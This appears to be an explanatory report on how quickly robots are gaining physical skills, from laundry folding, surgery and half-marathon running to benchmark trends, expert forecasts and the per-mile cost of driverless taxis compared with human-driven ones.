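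The trial did not establish that the robot could replace a worker. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving. If 96% means 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 86% to over 99%. If it means 960 in 1,000, the true rate would be between about 95% and 97%. If each success is one bracket rather than a full container, a container of ten would be entirely correct only 66% of the time. To compare the robot with people, Mercedes would have to publish the speed and error rate of the workers who normally do the job.

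### Household chores

Laundry is among the chores closest to being ready for use in homes. Robots from DYNA Robotics, the company behind the napkin-folding robot, have also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. Clothes are harder, and Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot takes about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans and about 20 times as long for an inside-out T-shirt. The T-shirt is slower than the towel, which has the same simple shape every time, because the robot has to find the opening, reach in and pull the cloth through without losing track of the sleeves.

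Physical Intelligence also has some of the best evidence that robots can transfer skills to new settings. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, put away clothes and made beds in new ones. It performed almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try.

Robots can do some kitchen cleaning tasks. Figure's humanoid has loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it. It worked about 40% more slowly than a person and left out small cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robot has wiped counters and cleaned a greasy pan. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen by February, and nobody had tested how well one handles dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher.

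In February Rivière and Denain could find no robot that had closed a trash bag. By July a Google DeepMind robot with five-fingered hands could tie one in 44% of attempts, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The same robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. To screw a bulb in, the robot must first line up the threads, which are already aligned when it unscrews one.

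The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, improved on an earlier model at many tasks. These are some of the laboratory results that 智东西 lists:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a pastry with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
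| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Most adults would score close to 100% on every row. The improvements are large, but the zeros in the middle column may make them look larger than they are. The July results included a score of 32% on a dustpan task, so either the two tests used different tasks or the earlier model in the table was not the best one available. Scores also vary so widely between tasks that a single average, such as the 12% success rate for household tasks that Stanford HAI reported, is a poor guide to performance on any particular chore.

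Furniture assembly was much further behind. In the closest demonstration, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held planks in position for a simple shelf while a person put in all the screws. It could work with only one kind of plank, and the last plank had special handles. To assemble a dressing table, a robot would also have to sort the fittings, use tools and follow dozens of steps in the right order.

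Cooking robots were already fast enough to be useful, but they could do only part of the job. Zippy, a pair of robotic arms that professional chefs use to cook meat, works at about 60% of human speed with ingredients that people have peeled and cut. Other robots have made an omelette or a peanut butter sandwich. No robot had cooked pasta or made a salad, apart from specialised machines such as the Thermomix, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

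Results like these also depend on how much practice a robot has had with the exact task. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed and Physical Intelligence attempted. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, with less than nine hours of training data for most tasks. That much data is quick to collect, but the owner of a household robot wouldn't want to spend a working day teaching it to use each new appliance.

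### Long jobs and recovery from mistakes

A robot must be very reliable at each step to finish a long job, because errors accumulate. If a job has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is $p^n$. With 20 steps, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes about 82% of jobs, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time finishes 98%. To finish 99% of jobs, a robot would need a success rate of 99.95% at each step.

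This calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose it gets one more try at each step, and $q$ is the share of failures that it notices and that leave the objects in a state where another try is possible. The chance of finishing is then

$$\left[\,p + (1-p)\,q\,p\,\right]^n$$

The first term is success at the first try. The second is a failure that the robot notices and puts right.

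| Success per try | Failures the robot can retry | Jobs of 20 steps finished |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 36% |
| 95% | Nine in ten | 86% |
| 99% | None | 82% |
| 99% | Half | 90% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 98% |
| 99.9% | None | 98% |

A robot that can recover from nine in ten of its failures by trying again therefore does about as well as one that fails a tenth as often. Engineers may find this easier to achieve than near-perfect control. In Amazon's stowing system, the device that turns each item to face the right way needs to succeed only 98% of the time because it can try again. If a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, the device fails twice on just one item in 2,500, and the system can send that item to a person.

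Whether a robot can recover from a mistake depends on the task. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, but one that drops a glass or burns an onion must start again with new materials. This is why Rivière and Denain single out cooking as a task where timing can make mistakes impossible to correct. Retrying also takes time, which a robot on a moving production line may not have.

The formula also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if the gripper slipped by chance, but a robot that has mistaken a glass door for an open doorway will probably make the same mistake again. People usually change their method after a failure, such as by turning the object round or using the other hand. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, says in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that people adjust after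 one or two mistakes, while robots still learn far less efficiently.

### Moving through buildings, streets and water

Robots that carry things have been in commercial use for years, though many are slow. Aethon's T3 robots travel between floors in hospitals at under 3 kilometres per hour, slower than a person walks. Amazon's Proteus moves loads of up to 400 kilograms across warehouse floors at about 4 kilometres per hour. At Narita Airport near Tokyo, self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors using lifts they can call electronically, although they may follow fixed routes. Robots that have to press lift buttons themselves take at least five times as long as people, because pressing a button is a small handling task.

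Wheeled delivery robots travel at about 7 kilometres per hour and four-legged ones at up to 15. Wheeled robots run for ten to 20 hours on a charge, compared with about two hours for the best four-legged ones, but they struggle on slopes and rough ground. They also occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. Both kinds work in small zones within a few cities, so their record doesn't show that they could replace couriers elsewhere.

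Robots have a clearer absolute advantage in places that are dangerous or out of reach for people. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater drone, can film pipelines and the seabed down to 300 metres, where a human diver would need elaborate support. It moves at only 1.5 knots (about 2.8 kilometres per hour), but its maker reports cost savings of up to 75% on some jobs. Driverless trucks haul ore in remote mines, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where radio signals from Earth arrive too late for anyone to steer it.

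A humanoid that must walk and handle objects in the same task faces both kinds of difficulty. Google DeepMind (2026) asked one to put a watering can in a green bin on a low shelf, so it had to walk to a table, pick up the can, carry it and bend down without falling over. Such a demonstration shows that the robot can do each part, but repeated trials are needed to measure how often it completes the whole task.

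### Running, table tennis and surgery

In April 2026 a self-steering humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. The winning robot a year earlier took two hours and 40 minutes.

Running at that speed requires great reliability. If each step covers 1.5 metres, a half-marathon takes about 14,000 steps. To have an even chance of finishing without a fall, a robot could fall only about once in 20,000 steps on average. If each step were only as reliable as a good handling system, at 99%, the robot would fall about once every 150 metres.

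Robots can manage this because running repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times. The robot mainly has to track its own body, which its sensors measure directly, and simulators model hard roads fairly accurately. If one step lands slightly off balance, the controller corrects the next. Engineers can train the controller on millions of simulated falls, scoring it simply on speed and staying upright. Strong motors also don't tire as muscles do, although they can overheat.

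Table tennis requires more perception, but every ball has the same size and weight, and its flight follows known physical laws. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. Sony AI's robot Ace, described in *Nature* in April 2026, won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Sony has since reported wins against professionals. Ace had cameras around the court to track the ball and its spin. Like the instruments in a racing drone's arena, they gave it help that a robot in somebody's kitchen would not have.

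A very fast robot may be world-class at table tennis and still need ten minutes to fold a basket of washing. This is because the ball touches the bat for about a thousandth of a second, whereas a robot folding a shirt is in contact with the cloth almost the whole time, and every touch changes the shape of what it must handle next. Engineers can describe the position of a ball with a few numbers, but not that of a shirt, and the next shirt will be made of different cloth.

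Surgery is the hardest case for this explanation, because tissue is soft and varies from one patient to the next. In July 2025 Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that their robot SRT-H had completed one phase of gallbladder removal on all eight pig organs they tried. In this 17-step phase, the robot puts clips on a duct and an artery and cuts each one between the clips. It did this without human intervention but took longer than a surgeon would.

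SRT-H did so well partly because it could recover from mistakes. One model chose the next step, or a correction if something had gone wrong, and passed it in words to a second model that moved the instruments. The task was also easier because the organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in eight attempts leave the robot's true success rate uncertain, because a robot that succeeds only 69% of the time would succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20. The experiment shows that a robot can learn a delicate procedure with a fixed order of steps, but surgeons would need far more evidence before trusting it with a patient.

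### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most developers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that robots can't learn skilled handling from videos of people, because the videos don't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect pressure, vibration and the first signs of slipping. Speech and image recognition improved with large amounts of data, but engineers already knew how to record sounds and pictures in a useful form, and they have no comparable tradition of recording touch.

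Brooks cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person picked up a match and lit it. With numbed fingertips, the same person took about four times as long, although they could still see everything.

Daniela Rus, director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, said that robots need better sensors because they "lack the skin-like sensing that humans do", according to the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us*. Aaron Parness, Amazon's director of robotics AI, told Amazon's news site that the typical robot is "numb and dumb". When it hits something unexpectedly, it either stops or pushes through, often without detecting the contact.

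Developers who train mainly on camera images can reply that people do many tasks through robots without feeling the objects. Kripner and Straka's operator, for example, almost always moved the chess king correctly while holding only the controlling arm. If a person can do a task by sight through a robot, the pictures must contain enough information to do it, and a policy could in principle learn to use that information. Cameras can also show indirect signs of force, such as a sponge being squashed or a cable beginning to bend.

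Some robots have already done precise work this way. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". A Skild AI robot put wireless earphones into their case and straightened any that were crooked, though magnets in the case probably helped.

These demonstrations disprove the claim that fine handling is impossible without touch, but they fit a weaker version of Brooks's argument, that handling is slower without it. The person with numb fingers eventually lit the match but took longer, and the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person. The robot's slowness is only suggestive evidence, because robots also lose time while their models compute the next movement, and some developers slow them down for safety.

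Amazon's experience supports both sides. Its earlier picking robots used cameras and suction cups, while Vulcan also has force sensors. Parness told Amazon that these gave it abilities "that were impossible for Amazon robots until now". Vulcan can feel when an item meets resistance and how much room is left in a bin. But Hudson and colleagues found that the main problem in packing tightly was predicting the available space from pictures before touching anything, since each failed attempt to make room wastes time. Vulcan's sensors are also much simpler than skin. They measure the overall force and twist on the tool, which is evidently enough to push books along a shelf but may not be enough to find the edge of a single page.

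Developers could help settle the dispute by training the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch data, then comparing its speed and success on objects it had never handled. If touch made little difference, the companies with the most video would have the advantage. A large difference would mean that much of the video they are now collecting is less useful than they hope, and that someone would have to record touch data from people's hands during thousands of hours of ordinary work.

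## How fast physical abilities are improving and what forecasters expect

Robots' scores on simulated tests of handling objects rose much faster in the second half of 2026 than in earlier years. If that pace lasted and carried over to real workplaces, a robot that now succeeds at a task half the time would be 99.9% reliable in under two years. At earlier rates of progress, reaching that reliability would take between seven and 17 years. Most expert forecasts predate the acceleration, and few consider physical work separately.

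### Time horizons for software and driving

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's results on more than a hundred software tasks:

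$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks $\beta$ averages about 0.6, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. If the curve still held at very high success rates, the same model would reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR has too few tasks to check that estimate, but the estimate shows how far a 50% horizon is from the reliability that most physical work requires.

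In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Models that operate a computer by looking at its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these were growing at similar rates. The slowest progress was in Tesla's driver-assistance system, whose horizon doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes

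$$\frac{\log_2 10}{0.6} = \frac{3.32}{0.6} \approx 5.5 \text{ years}$$

A horizon that doubles every four months grows tenfold in 13 months.

The data on Tesla are weak. METR took the average distance between disengagements (when the driver takes over) from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at random, once every $k$ hours on average, the car has a 50% chance of driving $k \ln 2$ (about $0.69k$) hours without one. Owners may use the system mainly where they expect it to work, which would make it look better than it is. METR considered it a bigger problem that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the necessary data.

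It is unclear from later results whether the trend continued. The trend implied an improvement of about 70% between July 2025 and October 2026, a period in which Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis. That improvement seems too small to explain the change, but the robotaxis work in limited areas and sometimes need remote operators, so their record isn't comparable with that of customers' cars.

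Waymo's record shows how much the apparent rate of progress depends on the measure. Its cars have hardly become safer relative to human drivers since their first 7.1 million driverless miles, but they now drive in several more cities and have covered 38 times that distance.

Time horizons are also a poor fit for much physical work, because they are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. METR left out benchmarks where that relationship was weak, such as questions about videos. The relationship is often weak for robots too. A humanoid can run a half-marathon, which takes the fastest people almost an hour, while a Google DeepMind robot failed in nearly two-thirds of its attempts to screw in a light bulb.

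### Trends measured on robots in 2026

Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, used a measure that doesn't depend on human working time. They compared 44 robot-control systems, released between December 2022 and October 2026, on four sets of simulated handling tasks. Few systems had taken every test, so the researchers linked the tests through the systems that had taken more than one, much as examiners compare exam papers of different difficulty. In simplified form, their model is

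$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\theta}{\delta}$$

where $P$ is the expected score, $\theta$ is the system's capability and $\delta$ is the difficulty of the task. The left side is the odds of success, so a system that is twice as capable has twice the odds. That raises a success rate of 50% to 67%, and one of 90% to 95%. To check the model, the researchers hid a system's results on one test and predicted its average score from the others. The predictions were off by 6.8 percentage points on average.

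Across all 44 systems, capability doubled every 8.5 months. The capability of the best system available at each date doubled about every 21 months until June 2026, and about every two months after that. The table shows how long a robot would take to become reliable at one task at each rate.

| Change in success rate | Best system's pace before June 2026 | Average pace of all systems | Best system's pace since June 2026 |
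|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 5.4 years | 2.2 years | 6 months |
| 90% to 99% | 5.9 years | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| 99% to 99.9% | 5.7 years | 2.4 years | 7 months |
| 50% to 99.9% | 17 years | 7 years | 20 months |

The acceleration also appears in the raw scores. On one set of tasks with randomised scenes, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. On RoboDojo, the hardest of the four sets, the best average score doubled from 21% to 42% within four months of its release in July. Anthropic has since reported 65% for Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model.

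But a few months is a short time to establish a trend, and developers may be learning what these particular tests reward. One system succeeded in 97% of trials on the oldest test but ranked only 38th of the 44 in general capability. Changes of scene also remain a serious problem. On one test, randomising the scene typically lowered a 50% success rate to 8%, a loss that would take about two and a half years to recover at the average pace of progress.

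Yang and colleagues forecast that around September 2027 the best system will succeed at least half the time on 90% of RoboDojo's tasks. That would be impressive progress, but a robot that succeeds half the time is still far from able to replace a worker.

All of those tests were simulated. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured a trend on real hardware. Nine general-purpose models each controlled a two-armed robot in six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a cap on a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task, of up to 40 moves each. Unfinished jobs earned partial credit. For example, putting two of three objects in a safe earned 50%.

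The best average score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. This trend can't last long, because the top score was already 48% and one more doubling would bring it almost to the maximum. Part of the improvement came from better use of the 40 moves. The thin wall of a bowl barely held the gripper open, so the gripper's sensor gave almost the same reading whether or not it had caught the bowl. Stronger models checked by lifting, while weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding. Five of the models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four in no more than 25%.

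Speed also improved, from about 12 steps of a task per hour for the fastest model in July to 54 for the fastest in September. But the model with the highest score completed only seven per hour and sometimes left an arm in a strained position until it overheated. Progress was also uneven across tasks. In 180 attempts at standing two bottles upright, the models never managed both and stood one up only six times, partly because the bottles were almost out of the arms' reach. Leet and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the test, to grade the attempts from video. The grades show no obvious bias towards its own attempts, since models from Google and Anthropic scored highest.

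How capable a system appears can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Astra ranked sixth among the 44 systems in the simulated comparison, but its average success rate was only 22% on *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark of robots' ability to take time into account.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent of three surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers responded. AI Impacts asked them when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", and about 250 people gave estimates for each task. On average, they thought it more likely than not that within ten years a machine would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee.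 They gave even odds that by about 2040 a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home without further human input.

Survey respondents also made forecasts about all work at once. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined answers gave even odds by 2047. Another group answered almost the same question about every occupation, and their answers gave even odds by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap, but they suggest that people may think of physical work when they picture occupations but not tasks. If so, the more widely quoted date of 2047 may reflect expectations about office work.

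Small changes in wording had a large effect. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task typically put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the questions about tasks and occupations and found a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Individual researchers disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter giving a probability below 1% and another quarter giving one above 60%.

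An older survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), found that 101 robotics experts were only slightly more pessimistic than 200 AI researchers. The median date for a 50% chance of machines doing everything was 2065 among the roboticists and 2061 among the AI researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The definition covers only non-physical work, so these dates aren't forecasts about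 robots. A system that outperformed most professionals at desk work would qualify even if it couldn't handle physical objects.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) included robots in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked people which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. A machine counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table gives the average probabilities from 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

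| Scenario | What robots can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Do the dishes as fast as people; robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Assist in any home or factory in the world | 14% | 13% | 18% |

These figures are for whole scenarios, which describe progress in research, writing and software as well as robotics. Respondents chose the best overall match, so someone who expected great progress in software but little in robotics might still have chosen the moderate or rapid scenario. Expectations for robots could therefore be lower than the table suggests.

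Driverless taxis made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in late 2024. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 7.3% in 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, roughly what doubling the share every year would give. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies must deal with regulations city by city. He and the median expert disagree about adoption, so his lower estimate doesn't imply that the cars will drive badly.

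Forecasters disagree in a similar way on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a live forecasting question about manual jobs. One professional forecaster, Nathan Metzger, considers it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Another, Ľuboš Saloky, describes humanoids as experimental because they are slow, expensive and bad at perceiving and handling things. Both could be right, since three years of progress at the recent pace would remove many of these faults.

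### How past forecasts turned out

Enough time has passed to check the forecasts in the first AI Impacts survey against what happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers that 352 machine-learning researchers gave in May and June 2016. About 30 respondents considered each of the physical tasks below.

| Task | Even odds by | What happened |
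|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Not met in February 2026, when a leading robot took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | Autumn 2024 | Probably not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, on two legs | Spring 2028 | Met in effect in April 2026 |

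The running result comes from a half-marathon in which the Honor humanoid averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than any human has run that distance. It succeeded about two years early, but the laundry task is more than four years overdue. An earlier scorecard, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, marked all three tasks as unmet.

A date with even odds should turn out too early about half the time, so one early result and two late ones don't show that the researchers were badly calibrated. But they expected robots to fold laundry six years before outrunning people, and robots outran people first. In the same survey, they gave even odds that AI would outperform people at driving a truck by 2027. That date hasn't arrived, but California's ban on driverless Waymos on its freeways suggests that some of the necessary skills are still unreliable.

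Researchers in the 2023 survey also misjudged the order in which AI would master another pair of tasks. They expected AI to wire a house in 17 years and to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 27. A proof made with AI settled one of those prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 24 years ahead of the forecast. Although the survey question required AI to work without further human input, the result is strong evidence that researchers' forecasts can be far too slow and that AI can improve much faster at abstract reasoning than at manual work.

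Forecasts of AI's ability to do software tasks have also been too cautious. On 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began answering, the longest task that any model could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the expected increase took less than three weeks.

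By contrast, promises about self-driving cars have been too optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began to remove the safety monitors from a much smaller fleet almost seven years after he said this. Companies gain investment and customers from optimistic dates, so their promises deserve less weight than anonymous survey answers.

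Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that robots can learn dexterity from video, made more cautious predictions in January 2018. He expected a driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2022. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, so his prediction was slightly too pessimistic, though far more accurate than Musk's promise. He also expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, which nobody can check yet.

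Some forecasts can't be checked. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and expected 40% within five years and 60% within ten. There is no agreed way to count such tasks, so we can't tell whether machines reached 40% in 2023. Forecasts like those about laundry and running are more useful because they can be checked with a stopwatch.

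### Whether automated research would speed up robotics

Some people expect progress in robotics to become much faster because AI will do the research. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI will soon do most AI research.
2. That research will include how to design and control robots.
3. Robots will improve about as fast as the research does.

The first premise has influential supporters. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, who emphasizes the long evolution of movement in explaining Moravec's paradox, is more doubtful. In a debate later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and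 a median date of 2040 for full automation, which would have to include physical work.

AI's progress in mathematics contributed a lot to Patel's change of mind, but it is only indirect evidence about robots. A computer can check a proof, whereas testing whether a robot can wire a house eventually requires a physical trial.

Surveys provide little help here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* presents a round of questions about whether AI-driven research could cause an explosion in AI's abilities, but the questions did not focus on robots. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines becoming able to do every task better than people. Robots would already outperform people by then, so this estimate doesn't address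 whether automated research would help them reach that point.

The evidence for the second premise is better, at least for control. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranked 39th in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, used the same software to command the robot and ranked sixth. Neither model had any robot training, so research that improves general-purpose models can improve robot control as a by-product. AI can also write robot software, as Claude did for the robot dog in Project Fetch.

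Improving a robot's body takes manufacturing and testing as well as design. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review divides robot engineering into designing components, assembling them into a body, and writing the algorithms that make the robot work. AI can propose a new gripper in minutes, but a factory still has to make it, and engineers have to test how quickly it wears out.

The third premise is the weakest. If AI speeds up only part of a research project, the remaining part limits how much faster the whole project can go:

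$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the time that AI speeds up, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is the overall speed-up. Suppose a robotics project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 thinking and programming and 40 building and testing. If AI makes the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project still takes 40.6 days, only about two and a half times faster. If AI also halves the building and testing time by choosing better experiments and running more of them in simulation, the project takes 20.6 days. That is almost five times faster, which would be a dramatic change but much less than a factor of 100.

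Companies can also run tests in parallel. To show by the usual standard of evidence that a robot is at least 99.9% reliable, they need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At two minutes each, these would take one robot 100 hours, or 100 robots one hour. Testing is a modest obstacle for short, safe tasks. It is much harder to speed up when a test takes months, such as finding out how a robot's hand wears, or when mistakes are expensive. Leet and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers stopped testing Astra on real arms after 33 recorded trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

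*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) covers nearly a decade of one team's work and gives a sense of what has limited progress so far. In 2022 the team built a tool that let operators assemble and edit a robot's routines on screen instead of coding each one, and its library of routines grew rapidly. In 2024 it made the routines faster and began to rely less on printed markers to show the robot where things were. In 2025 it moved to a robot with five-fingered hands. Capable AI could probably have built the 2022 tool much sooner, but the 2025 advance also needed a suitable hand, which a software company can't produce by running more copies of a model.

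The argument from automated research is stronger if there are many robots, because each can collect data while it works. Bank of America expects annual shipments of humanoids to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). If the robots shipped in 2026 all worked ten hours a day, they would take about 2.7 years to record 100,000 years of experience, which is Goldberg's estimate of the data gap. Those shipped in 2030 would take 73 days. Much of that data would be repetitive, and robots have to be good enough to sell before they can collect it. But if companies can sell robots that are merely adequate, the data shortage could end quite suddenly, giving AI researchers far more to work with.

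## What a driverless mile and a robot hour cost

Companies will buy robots that do a job adequately, but no better, only if they cost less than people doing the same work. A driverless vehicle saves a driver's wages but needs sensors, computers and support staff. On plausible assumptions, a driverless taxi is much cheaper to run than one with a well-paid driver, even if it drives nearly half its miles empty. The saving on trucks is smaller and less certain. Robots that work several times slower than people save money only if they are very cheap.

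### Cost per unit of useful work

The cost of one unit of useful work, such as a mile with a passenger or a correctly sorted parcel, is roughly

$$c = \frac{\dfrac{P}{L} + E + M + I + H}{q}$$

Here $P$ is the purchase price, including interest, and $L$ is the machine's working life in miles or hours. $E$ is energy, $M$ is maintenance and cleaning, $I$ is insurance and $H$ is human support, all per mile or per hour. The paid output $q$ is the share of a taxi's miles that carry a passenger, or the number of items a robot handles correctly in an hour. If a support worker costs $w$ an hour and looks after $n$ machines, $H$ is $w/n$ per machine-hour. Research is a separate cost because a company pays for it however much its machines work.

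Halving $q$ doubles the cost of each unit, however well the machine drives or grips.

### Waymo's empty miles

Waymo's California records show how much $q$ can change in a few months. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the company's reports to the state's utilities commission for the third quarter of 2026. The second-quarter mileage and ride totals below follow from the percentage changes Hubbard gives.

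| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Average ride | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Miles with no passenger | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Miles driven per passenger mile | 1.70 | 1.92 |

If a mile of driving cost the same in both quarters, a passenger mile became 13% more expensive. More than four-fifths of the extra miles were driven without passengers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo was preparing to open new areas, or that the freeway pause left its cars badly distributed. The first and last of these could be temporary. Rides were weak in July and August but reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September.

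The 1.92 miles driven per passenger mile are still far below the five or more that would cancel Waymo's advantage in injury crashes.

To compare costs with those of a human-driven taxi, suppose a driverless car costs $120,000 with its sensors and lasts 300,000 miles. Suppose also that a taxi driver costs $30 an hour and averages 15 miles per hour. All the figures here are invented except Waymo's share of miles with a passenger.

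| Cost per mile | Driverless taxi | Taxi with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car and equipment | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Energy | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Maintenance and cleaning | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Insurance | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Driver or support staff | $0.15 | $2.00 |
| Total | $0.90 | $2.40 |
| Share of miles with a passenger | 52.1% | 60% |
| Cost per passenger mile | $1.73 | $4.00 |

An average Waymo ride of 4.25 miles would cost about $7.30 to provide, compared with $17 for a ride with a driver. On these assumptions, the driverless taxi would stay cheaper as long as at least 23% of its miles carried a passenger.

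The result depends mostly on the driver's pay. If drivers earned less than about $9.50 an hour, the human-driven ride would be cheaper. A robotaxi could therefore cost less than a human-driven ride in San Francisco but more in a city with low wages, even if it crashed less often than the local drivers.

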